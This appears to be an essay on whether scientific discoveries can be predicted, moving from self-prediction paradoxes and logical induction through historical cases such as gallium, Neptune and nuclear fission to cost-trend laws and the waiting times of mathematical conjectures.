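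This happens even if the predictor announces nothing, which Scriven thought made the case interesting. Everyone knew that announcing a prediction can spoil it, and a psychologist can avoid that by keeping quiet. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not", he wrote.

He also considered the reply that the person is perfectly predictable, because he always does the opposite of what the predictor expects. This works when there are only two options, since an onlooker who knows the prediction also knows the choice. With a hundred options, the onlooker knows only that the person will avoid one of them. There is also a limit to how many predictors the person can prove wrong. If he has n options and each predictor names a different one, he can prove at most n − 1 of them wrong, because he has to choose something.

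In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the proof has a hidden premise, which is that the predictor and the person, whom they call the avoider, can both have enough computing power at once. The predictor needs enough to finish its calculation, or its failure proves nothing. The avoider needs enough to duplicate that calculation. But how much each needs depends on how much calculating the other does.

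Suppose the avoider has time for a million steps of calculation before he must choose. A predictor with time for a hundred million steps can simulate all his deliberations, including his attempt to duplicate the prediction. It finds that he runs out of time and settles for, say, the first option, so it predicts his choice correctly. If the limits are swapped, the avoider duplicates the prediction and chooses the other option. Neither case supports Scriven's conclusion that some person is unpredictable in principle.

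Lewis and Richardson accepted the weaker conclusion that every possible predictor has some possible avoider that defeats it, but denied that any one avoider defeats every possible predictor. The two claims differ in the same way as "for every whole number there is a larger one", which is true, and "there is a whole number larger than every other", which is false. They also considered an avoider who could calculate without limit. If the predictor could do the same, each would have to wait for the other to finish, and neither would ever stop. They refused to count endless calculation as possible even in principle.

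The proofs show that every forecaster, human or machine, has some question that it cannot answer correctly in advance. This gives Popper's argument only limited support, because no proof of this type shows that a particular scientific question, such as whether a certain compound superconducts at room temperature, is one that nobody can answer in advance.

### Predictors inside and outside

In a 1967 lecture, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay supposed that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork and that a computer could predict its behaviour without disturbing it. If the brain's owner then learns the prediction, this changes the brain, but the prediction was based on the brain as it was before. A forecast can therefore be correct for the scientists observing the brain and yet give its owner no compelling reason to accept it.

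Takács revives this argument in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. In her example, Peter has complete data about his own brain and reads on a monitor what he is going to decide. The prediction followed from the laws of nature and the state of his brain before he read it, but reading it changed that state. She concludes that he can never know his decision in advance, since he can always contradict the prediction.

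Her premises do not support such a general conclusion. Reading a forecast changes the reader's brain, but it need not change the decision. If Peter reads that he will catch his usual train, he will probably catch it. MacKay's argument shows that a forecaster who intends to tell Peter the forecast must allow for his reaction, but not that his reaction would make every forecast false.

Takács also describes a version of the contrary machine in which a superintelligent predictor called SIP9000 knows every law of physics and has unlimited computing power. At 11:59 it has to press a red or a blue button to predict whether a red or a blue lamp will be lit at noon. A simple circuit called the Negator detects which button it has pressed and lights the other lamp. SIP9000 must fail, even though it knows exactly how the circuit works.

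But SIP9000 fails only at the odd task of pressing the button that matches the lamp when someone has wired the box to keep them different. It can still predict which lamp will light. If it decides to press the blue button, it can write "red" on a piece of paper that the circuit cannot detect, and be right. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) argues similarly that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction.

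Philosophers disagree about how far it helps a predictor to be outside the system it predicts. Stefaan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the world it predicts, the system learns of the prediction, and the system acts against it. On their view, a predictor outside the universe would escape the paradox. Victor Gijsbers answered in 2023 that being outside doesn't help if the system can run the same algorithm as the predictor, and he linked the paradox to the halting problem. Takács agrees with Gijsbers.

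Each position fits one of the machines described above. The Negator has to detect a button, so a hidden forecast defeats it. Contrary runs the forecasting program itself, so hiding the forecast achieves nothing. To predict Contrary, the forecaster also needs something Contrary cannot copy, such as a longer calculation or data that Contrary lacks. A forecaster that has this advantage and hides its results from the system can predict it, whether the forecaster is inside or outside the universe. Takács goes too far in concluding that no deterministic system can be predicted, because some, such as a pendulum clock, cannot run a physicist's calculation or react to it.

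In *The limits of predictability*, Korolev describes how far this escape could go. Even a Laplace's demon that knew everything about the present could not answer some questions about the future without consulting a higher-order demon, whose powers exceed those of any ordinary computer. But a forecaster predicting a weaker system needs only greater powers than that system has.

### Two forecasters that predict each other

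David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, has proved a limit that more computing power cannot remove. His proof concerns what he calls an inference device, which could be a scientist with a supercomputer and superb experimental equipment (Marshall 2018). The limit applies whether the device gets its knowledge by observing the world, controlling it, predicting what comes next or working out what happened in the past, and it holds under any laws of physics.

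The simplest form of the limit concerns a device that answers yes-or-no questions. Someone asks it, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers "yes", its answer was not "no", so it is wrong. If it answers "no", it is wrong as well. Every such device therefore has at least one question it cannot answer correctly.

Wolpert extends this to pairs of forecasting systems. Suppose rival companies own systems A and B, and each company can choose its question independently of the other. One asks A, "Will B answer yes?" and the other asks B, "Will A answer no?" The two systems cannot both be right, however powerful they are. If A correctly answers "yes", then B answers "yes", which is right only if A answered "no". If A correctly answers "no", then B answers "no", which is right only if A answered "yes".

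System A could still predict system B without error, as long as B cannot do the same to A. Two AI systems that forecast research and adjust their own work to each other's forecasts can't both be fully reliable about each other, but a system that does no research of its own could in principle predict one that does.

### An AI that forecasts research

An AI system that takes part in research faces the limits on self-prediction, but in practice they are often mild. Suppose it works in a materials laboratory and has to forecast which compounds the laboratory will have tested by December. Its own suggestions will decide part of the list. But it doesn't have to behave like Contrary, so it can forecast that it will suggest a certain compound and then suggest it. People predict their own behaviour this way whenever they make a plan and keep to it.

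The system cannot predict the full course of its own future reasoning without carrying out that reasoning or something equivalent to it. If the reasoning would end in a discovery, a complete forecast would contain the discovery. This is Popper's informal argument applied to a machine, and it has the same exceptions. For example, the system can still give a credence of 0.7 that it will solve a problem by December, based on how it did on similar problems.

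Whether a material superconducts depends on its structure, not on whether people in the laboratory have read the prediction or want to refute it. The contrary machine can refute a forecast only because its behaviour depends on that forecast. In research, the things that depend on forecasts in this way are human and institutional: which questions people pursue, how much money they get, when they finish and what precautions they take. The proofs therefore cast more doubt on predictions of whether and when somebody will perform an experiment than on predictions of its result.

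If researchers read the AI's forecasts, the AI also has to predict their reaction. Suppose it publishes a probability that a laboratory will reach some goal by 2030. The more likely success looks, the less extra money the laboratory's funders provide, so that the real probability is 0.9 minus half the published one. If the AI publishes 0.9, the real probability falls to 0.45, so the forecast is badly wrong. If it publishes 0.6, the real probability is also 0.6, so the forecast is right even though everyone has read it.

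The economist Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that election forecasters can always find a figure that stays accurate after publication if voters' reactions change smoothly as the published figure changes. His proof doesn't apply to the contrary machine, because its reaction jumps from certainly printing 1 to certainly printing 0 when the forecast changes. Most groups of researchers and funders probably react more gradually, but a forecaster would need to know their reactions quite well to find the right figure.

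Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Suppose investors will back a technology only if a respected forecaster gives it a good chance. Then a published probability of 0.8 could attract enough money to make itself true, and a published probability of 0.1 could make itself true by keeping the money away. Both would be accurate. An AI that knew all this would still have to choose between them, and the choice would help to determine whether the technology came into existence. (Korolev's undecidable questions also arise where predictions fulfil themselves.)

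A warning usually has the opposite effect. If an AI tells a review committee that a project is likely to cause an accident, and the committee adds safeguards, there may be no accident. Someone who scores the forecast as an unconditional prediction will mark it wrong, although the warning served its purpose. The AI can avoid this by predicting that the probability of an accident is 0.2 if the laboratory runs the project without further safeguards. The committee's decision to add safeguards then does not falsify the forecast. To test how accurate such a system is, its developers could have it make other forecasts that nobody in the field sees until the results are in.

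### Computations without a shortcut

Even if the subject never learns of the forecast, the calculation may take too long. To sum the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, one can perform 999 additions, or multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result. Many processes seem to have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn their outcome is to go through the steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility. Computer scientists proved in the 1960s that some problems require a great deal of computing time, whatever method one uses. For a particular process, however, it is often unclear whether no shortcut exists or nobody has found one.

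Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of agent live on a grid, and each is content unless too many of its neighbours, perhaps more than 70 per cent, belong to the other type. Starting from a random arrangement, the agents sort themselves into separate neighbourhoods, which is surprising given how tolerant they are. Nobody can deduce the final pattern directly from the rules, so researchers run the model step by step.

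The philosopher Mark Bedau considers such patterns unpredictable in an important sense. Lohse disagrees, because a computer can run through the steps faster than a real neighbourhood would change, in time to give a forecast. If scientists did not count this as prediction, they would also have to exclude much of what they now call prediction. Lohse also notes that people may be able to predict the type of pattern without a full simulation. A town council could then expect segregation without knowing which group would live on which streets.

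The defence works only if the simulation is faster than the thing it simulates. Chemists can sometimes calculate a compound's properties faster than a laboratory could make it. But training a large AI model is itself a computation, and the company doing it is already using about the fastest hardware it has, so an exact simulation would give no advance notice. The company can only estimate the outcome from smaller runs or past experience, and the estimate might be wrong.

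Simulating the whole of science would be much harder, because it would mean reproducing the scientists' thinking as well as the experiments. In practice, therefore, the lack of a shortcut limits detailed forecasts more than the contrary machine does. It is a less absolute obstacle, though, since a better theory or a faster computer can reduce it, and it does not prevent anyone from giving a probability.

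### Probabilities for statements not yet proved

Ordinary probability theory requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. A mathematician who gives a credence of 0.8 to an unproved conjecture breaks this rule if the axioms imply that the conjecture is true, or that it is false. So does someone who knows a program's text but is unsure what it will print. The theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty, which comes from an unfinished calculation rather than from missing facts about the world.

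In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a solution in *Logical Induction*. They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 80 cents represents a credence of 0.8. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast computer program could follow, including strategies that look for patterns in the statements proved so far.

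The market meets the standard if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a fast program could detect, a trader could exploit it indefinitely. "Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day the algorithm brings in another trader, limits what the traders can lose, works out what they would buy and sell at every possible set of prices, and chooses prices at which together they can gain almost nothing. Such prices are guaranteed to exist by the same fixed-point theorem that Simon had used for elections.

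It follows that if a fast program produces an endless series of provable statements with longer and longer proofs, the market learns to give the later statements probabilities close to 1 when they come up, long before the prover reaches them. If the statements concern remote digits of pi, and no fast program can predict those digits better than chance, the market learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 0.1.

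The market can even deal with a version of the contrary machine, in which each of a series of statements asserts that the market will give it a probability below 0.5 on a certain day. Such a statement is true if the market gives it 0.3 and false if the market gives it 0.7. A forecaster restricted to "yes" and "no" would be wrong every time. The market's probabilities for these statements approach 0.5, and no trader can profit from them without limit. So a forecaster can be reliable in a well-defined sense even about questions designed to defeat it, if it answers with probabilities.

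But these guarantees hold only in the long run. Someone could replace the market's prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the market would still meet the standard. A user cannot work out from the theorems how long to wait before the prices become trustworthy. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

The market also trades mathematical statements, which a proof can settle, in a language fixed from the start. Scientific questions usually need experiments, and some discoveries introduce concepts that no language yet contains. The market cannot price a possibility nobody has conceived, because there is no statement to trade. Even when people can describe a danger, a committee deciding whether to allow an experiment has to rely on one probability on one day, and logical induction guarantees nothing about any individual probability.

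## Discoveries that were foreseen and discoveries that were not

The proofs about self-prediction don't show how often people foresee discoveries in practice, and the historical record is mixed. Several times, scientists have described something in detail years before anyone found it. Other discoveries surprised everyone, including the people who made them.

### Predictions drawn from a theory

In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described three elements that nobody had seen. He had arranged the known elements by atomic weight in a table, with chemically similar elements in the same column, and left gaps where no known element fitted. He called the missing element below aluminium "eka-aluminium". The French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found it in 1875 and named it gallium.

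| Property | Eka-aluminium, as Mendeleev predicted it | Gallium, as chemists measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (grams per cubic centimetre) | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Melting point | Low | 29.8 °C |
| Atoms in the oxide | Two of the element to three of oxygen | The same |
| Density of the oxide | 5.5 | 5.9 |

*Mendeleev's predictions* (Stewart, 2018) explains that Mendeleev got his figures by interpolating between neighbouring elements. For the gap below silicon, he predicted an atomic weight of 72. The elements above and below the gap, silicon (28) and tin (118), average 73, and those on either side, eka-aluminium (68) and arsenic (75), average 71.5. Germanium, which filled the gap in 1886, has an atomic weight of 72.6. Mendeleev's prediction of gallium's density was more accurate than the first measurement. Lecoq de Boisbaudran initially found a density of 4.7, and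 got 5.9 only after Mendeleev suggested that he purify his sample.

Mendeleev made other predictions with less care and less success. Five of them were roughly right, but five more failed because he had not allowed for the lanthanides, a run of very similar metals that did not fit his columns. Late in life he predicted two elements lighter than hydrogen, which do not exist. The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri counts eight successes and seven failures. Stewart thinks this is too harsh, since five of the failures came from a single mistake.

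The table also did not predict argon, which chemists discovered in 1894, or the other noble gases, because it had no column for them. Mendeleev added the column only after chemists had found the gases. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, argue that fitting known elements such as argon into the table contributed as much to its success as the famous predictions did.

The discovery of Neptune also began with a theory. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's law of gravitation required, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. Johann Galle received Le Verrier's letter at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the predicted place. Le Verrier was less accurate about the orbit, putting the planet's average distance from the Sun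 at about 36 times the Earth's instead of about 30.

In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury, which was also straying slightly from its predicted orbit, and proposed another unknown planet closer to the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan, and several reported seeing it, but it does not exist. Einstein explained Mercury's motion in 1915 with a new theory of gravitation. Le Verrier could describe a new planet because he knew from Newton's theory how planets behave, but no one in 1859 could have described Einstein's theory.

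In 1964 the physicist Peter Higgs and several others independently proposed a field that gives other particles their mass, and Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle, now called the Higgs boson. Physicists later worked out how often a Higgs boson of any given mass would decay into each kind of lighter particle. The theory did not fix the mass, so experimenters had to search one range after another. In 2012 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the particle at about 133 times the mass of a proton. For decades, physicists had a detailed prediction of how the particle would behave but no good way to predict when experiments would confirm it. The outcome was also uncertain, and Stephen Hawking lost a 100-dollar bet that nobody would find the particle.

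These cases fit the repaired version of Popper's argument, under which people can confidently predict the content of a discovery only if they already have strong evidence for it. Mendeleev had such evidence for gallium's density because he already had his periodic table. A Popperian can say that most of the growth in knowledge had therefore happened by 1871. But Mendeleev had no gallium, and did not know which minerals contained it or how to extract it. So a useful part of a discovery's content can be available well before the rest.

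### Discoveries that nobody expected

On 8 November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting in Würzburg with a cathode-ray tube, which carries a high-voltage current through thin gas. He had covered the tube with black card, yet a screen a few feet away began to glow. Within weeks he had used the rays that caused the glow to photograph the bones in his wife's hand. A surgeon in 1890 might have wished for a way to find a bullet without cutting the patient open, but had no grounds for predicting that physicists would soon provide one.

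Röntgen's discovery led to another, by Henri Becquerel. Cartwright (2024), in *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split*, recounts how Becquerel began experimenting with uranium salts in Paris in 1896, thinking that sunlight might make them emit radiation, and soon found that they emitted it without sunlight. The photographic inventor Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor had reported invisible radiation from uranium salts by 1861, and Becquerel's father had mentioned the finding in an 1868 book, but nobody took it further for nearly thirty years. Then, in the same year as Becquerel, Silvanus Thompson made the same discovery in London and learned from a colleague that he was too late.

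High-temperature superconductivity was a different kind of surprise, because physicists had been looking for better superconductors for decades. By 1973 the record temperature was 23 kelvin (23 degrees above absolute zero), and many theorists believed that the limit was not much higher than 30. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 35 kelvin in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. Few people had thought to look at such materials, since most ceramics are insulators. Within a year other researchers had a related ceramic that worked at 93 kelvin, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can reach.

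A forecaster in 1985 could have asked whether anyone would find a material that superconducts above 50 kelvin, and might well have answered "no" with good scientific support. The apparent physical limit on the temperature held only if superconductivity always worked by the mechanism physicists already understood.

### The nuclear chain reaction, 1914–1939

The history of nuclear energy includes nearly every kind of prediction, with very different success. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had worked out that radioactive elements turn into other elements, and by 1904 Rutherford was writing of an enormous store of energy in their atoms. Physicists knew from then on that the energy existed, but not whether anybody could release it faster than the atoms did by themselves.

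Novelists wrote about atomic energy long before anyone could use it. In H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist named Holsten learns how to induce radioactivity in heavy elements in 1933, and atomic energy later powers cities and ships. A world war follows in 1956, fought with atomic bombs. The Nuclear Museum explains that these bombs explode continuously, unlike real ones. A 1915 novel by Arthur Train and the physicist Robert Wood compared the energy in an ounce of uranium to that from burning ten tons of coal. Splitting every atom in the ounce would release about as much energy as burning eighty tons.

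Wells was mainly making a conditional prediction. He asked what people could do if they had a way to speed up the release of atomic energy, and he had good scientific grounds for expecting both great benefits and terrible weapons. He had no comparable grounds for the novel's date of 1933. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced artificial radioactivity in early 1934, but the closeness of the two dates was luck.

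In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". His colleagues in Cambridge had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each hit released far more energy than the proton had carried. But nuclei repel protons, so nearly all the protons missed. The experiment as a whole used more energy than it produced, which gave Rutherford reason for doubt. In the same speech he recalled that in 1907, in the same city, Lord Kelvin had declared the atom indestructible.

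The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London. Cartwright dates what followed to the next day, though Szilard remembered the date only vaguely. While crossing a street, he thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave out two, those two could split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on. After about eighty doublings, the number of atoms splitting at once would equal the number in half a kilogram of uranium. In a small lump most of the neutrons would escape, so the chain reaction would need a large enough mass.

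Szilard could therefore state what condition an element had to meet and what would follow if one did. He could also describe a test, which was to bombard each of the 92 known elements with neutrons and see whether more came out than went in. But he did not know whether any element would pass. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the weapon, notes that nobody had yet observed such a reaction. He also did not know how much energy each step would release, how fast the reaction would run, or how much material it would need.

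His guesses about these things were mostly wrong. He first suspected beryllium, because its published mass suggested it could break apart and release energy, but the figures were misleading because physicists had the mass of helium wrong. The patent he applied for in 1934 describes a chain that alternates between beryllium and carbon, using heavy relatives of the neutron that nobody had detected. It mentions uranium only as a possible source of X-rays, though a passage he removed before the final version named uranium and thorium as elements that might break up. He looked for £2,000 to test the elements one by one, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed.

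An official who read the patent in 1935 could reasonably have dismissed it. Szilard nevertheless assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because Wells had given him an idea of what a chain reaction would mean. The physicist Anderson's simple, though incomplete, explanation of what had prepared Szilard to invent the chain reaction was that he had read Wells. But Szilard remembered the novel as impressive fiction that had not made him wonder whether such things could happen. Wells seems to have influenced his judgment of the danger more than his physics.

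Other physicists were already doing the crucial experiment. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made elements heavier than uranium. The review *Nuclear fission* (2026) reports that a team in Paris got similar results that were hard to interpret. That year the chemist Ida Noddack objected that perhaps "the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments". She was right, and Fermi's group had almost certainly been splitting uranium without realising it. But she had no direct evidence, and *Nuclear fission and fusion in a random-walk model* (2022) records that nobody followed up her suggestion at the time.

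In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium among the products of bombarded uranium. Barium atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium atoms. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, which Frisch called fission. Within weeks, laboratories in Europe and North America had confirmed fission and shown that it released neutrons. Szilard, Fermi and others quickly saw that a chain reaction was possible if each fission released more than one neutron on average. Fermi and his colleagues ran the first reactor in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

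By the end of 1934, Wells had described the consequences, Szilard the condition for a chain reaction, and Noddack the mechanism. Nobody had combined these ideas, and none of the three had the evidence to be confident. If an Italian official had asked that year whether Fermi's research could lead to a catastrophe, the best possible answer would have been that atoms contained enough energy, but no known process could release it on a large scale. It would have added that one cheap experiment was worth doing, to see whether uranium gave out extra neutrons. After December 1938, physicists no longer had to guess at the mechanism, and during the war they could calculate much of what a nuclear explosion would do.

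### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistakes like Rutherford's into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, a forecaster has the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. Clarke's examples include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wright brothers flew that no combination of known materials and machinery could make a practical flying machine. In a failure of imagination, a forecaster reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke put Rutherford in this group because fission was unknown in 1933.

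That seems right, although Szilard's response shows that Rutherford also underestimated what he already knew, since the neutron had been discovered in his own laboratory. He could safely have said that no process known in 1933 could produce useful power from atoms, but he went on to say that people were unlikely ever to manage it. Whether they would depended on discoveries that other people had yet to make.

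Clarke's distinction is hard to apply in advance. A forecaster who suspected that a vital fact was missing would still not know which one, and in 1933 nobody could have told from Rutherford's reasoning alone whether it was a failure, let alone which kind. Both categories also cover only people who were too sceptical, while Le Verrier, for example, was too confident about Vulcan. Cartwright mentions 1950s forecasts of small reactors in all sorts of places, which never materialised, and he thinks regulation was probably the reason.

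### Discoveries made more than once

If two people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, the discovery probably did not depend on either of them. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases, including calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) says these cases suggest that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. Merton added that scholars had kept rediscovering this idea for centuries.

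Merton had gone further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once need special explanation. An explanation is usually available, because researchers tend to stop looking for a result once they see it in print. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, since a discovery made only once need not count against it.

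The lists are also open to the objection that a compiler who describes inventions vaguely enough can find a match for almost any of them. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons both invented steam turbines in the 1880s, for instance, but the turbines were of different types. Pairs of scientific papers that report the same finding also vary in how nearly identical they are, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine.

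*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* deals with this by using stricter and looser definitions. It covers about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 of them (55 per cent), more than one inventor had at least described a workable idea or made a serious attempt. In 72 (38 per cent), more than one had succeeded or come close. The looser count includes Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, which he probably never built and could not have made work with the materials of the time. Many of the decisions about whether inventions were the same, and whether they were made independently, were still matters of judgement.

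Studies that start from ordinary research find much lower rates of multiple discovery. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, notes that a list of examples shows that multiple discovery can happen but not how often. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5 per cent of projects would be beaten before they were finished. A study of protein structures, a field with unusually complete records, found a rate of 2.9 per cent.

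Clancy uses such figures to estimate what would happen if a researcher abandoned an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the probability that nobody does so within twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. For an idea that many people recognise as important, the yearly chance might be 10 per cent, which lowers that probability to 12 per cent. He concludes that abandoned ideas probably change the details of science but not its main lines. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are working on them.

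The Cold War provided a rough test, since American and Soviet mathematicians had limited contact for decades. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, then found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. A discovery can apparently be within reach for a long time without a second group making it.

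Multiple discovery is also weaker evidence of predictability than it looks. Becquerel and Thompson both discovered radioactivity in 1896, which suggests that someone was bound to find it soon after Röntgen discovered X-rays, but nobody had predicted it. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas held that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place but cannot be known in advance.

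Forecasters can predict a discovery better when they know that rivals are pursuing it. In the early twentieth century, several chemists were trying to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure, and an observer who knew of them had good reason to expect that one would succeed. Knowing about such rivals supports an occurrence prediction, though it doesn't reveal which catalyst will work. It also doesn't help predict discoveries that nobody is pursuing. The legal scholar Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, says that almost all significant new technologies have several independent inventors, and that the exceptions often come from accidents or experimental errors. Those exceptions would include some of the dangers that researchers find by accident.

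### What hand-picked cases can show

Mendeleev, Le Verrier and Higgs each described a discovery before it was made, which refutes the claim that nobody can ever do so. But all three worked out the consequences of theories they already had, so their successes do not refute the narrower claim that nobody can predict the content of a radically new theory. Nobody foresaw X-rays, which shows that scientists do not always get warning of what they are about to find, but does not prove that nobody could have foreseen them.

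Such cases cannot give a success rate, however many there are, because people choose them after learning how they turned out. Writers retell the story of gallium far more often than that of gnomium, a nonexistent element that two German chemists proposed around 1890 to explain why cobalt and nickel seemed to be in the wrong order. Even for a single forecaster, the rate depends on which predictions are counted. Mendeleev's three detailed predictions were all correct, but Scerri counts fifteen predictions, of which eight were correct. A fair estimate would require collecting forecasts before their outcomes were known, including all those that would otherwise be forgotten.

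## Trends in the pace of discovery

Cost records can be used to test forecasts without picking out the famous ones. A researcher can choose a rule, apply it to every year in a record using only the earlier figures, and count all the resulting forecasts, good and bad. These forecasts concern only the pace of improvement, not what engineers will invent, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which.

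### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, about every two years in the usual version. In the general form that researchers now test, Moore's law states that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(−rt)

If the rate r is 0.10, the cost falls by just under 10 per cent a year and halves in about seven years.

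Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane manufacture, proposed a different rule in 1936. On his account the cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far:

cost = a × (total production so far)^(−w)

If w is one third, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 21 per cent. People often attribute this to learning by doing.

The two laws imply different policies. If Moore's law describes the cause of progress, a government that wants cheap solar power needs only to wait, while under Wright's law it can speed up progress by ordering more panels. By the same reasoning, a government could slow a worrying technology by restricting production only if Wright's law holds. But the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out that the laws become indistinguishable when total production grows exponentially. If it grows at a rate g, Moore's law turns into Wright's law with w = r/g.

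Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these laws and four variants on 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with the later data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Sahal's explanation requires. Forecast accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the law, and beer and aluminium were among the technologies that were easy to forecast.

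Errors grew as the team forecast further ahead. The team forecast that electricity from solar panels on houses would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range was therefore four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

### How fast the errors grow

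Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a model that also predicts its own errors. They treated the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y this year = y last year + μ + n

The drift μ is the average yearly change, negative for an improving technology, and n is a random shock. Shocks accumulate in this model. If a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar modules one year, the price resumes its fall from the new, higher level and does not return to the old trend line.

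To make a forecast, they started from the latest cost and continued the average change of the previous m years. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error after τ years is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks still to arrive. The second comes from misjudging the drift, and it grows with the square of the horizon because a forecaster with the wrong slope moves further from the truth every year. For a technology whose yearly shocks are about 10 per cent, the formula gives these typical errors:

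| Years ahead | Using the last 5 yearly changes | Using the last 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong by a factor of 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, because fast progress in one year tends to continue into the next. After they allowed for this correlation, the spread of the errors fitted the model well. Part of this agreement was guaranteed, because they had set the strength of the correlation to match those same errors, but a single value for it fitted nearly all twenty horizons.

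Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. The model's figures give a middle forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a roughly 5 per cent chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013. A forecaster could make this prediction without knowing how anyone would improve a solar cell. Such forecasts also compare well with expert opinion in at least one case, since experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for decades.

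The result involves some hindsight, however. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their full records showed no significant improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to exclude nuclear power and keep solar power. The evidence is also weaker for whole economies than for single products. *Technological knowledge progress* (2023) applied the same laws to 66 developing and emerging economies and got mixed results.

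Cost trends are probably steady because each one averages over many small inventions, and a good year for one component may offset a bad year for another. This averaging doesn't apply to a single large discovery. Extrapolating a trend also requires past data. The price record for solar modules begins in the 1950s, so nobody in 1930 could have used it to forecast later prices.

### How long conjectures stay open

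Mathematics provides a record of discoveries themselves, because mathematicians often publish a conjecture long before anyone settles it. In 2010 *New Scientist* used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a 50 per cent chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem is, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose solution it can quickly check. Readers objected that the sample left out unsolved problems, which makes waiting times look too short.

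Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 still open. They could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has the same chance of being settled each year, about 1 per cent, however long it has been open. Under that model, the average wait is about 100 years.

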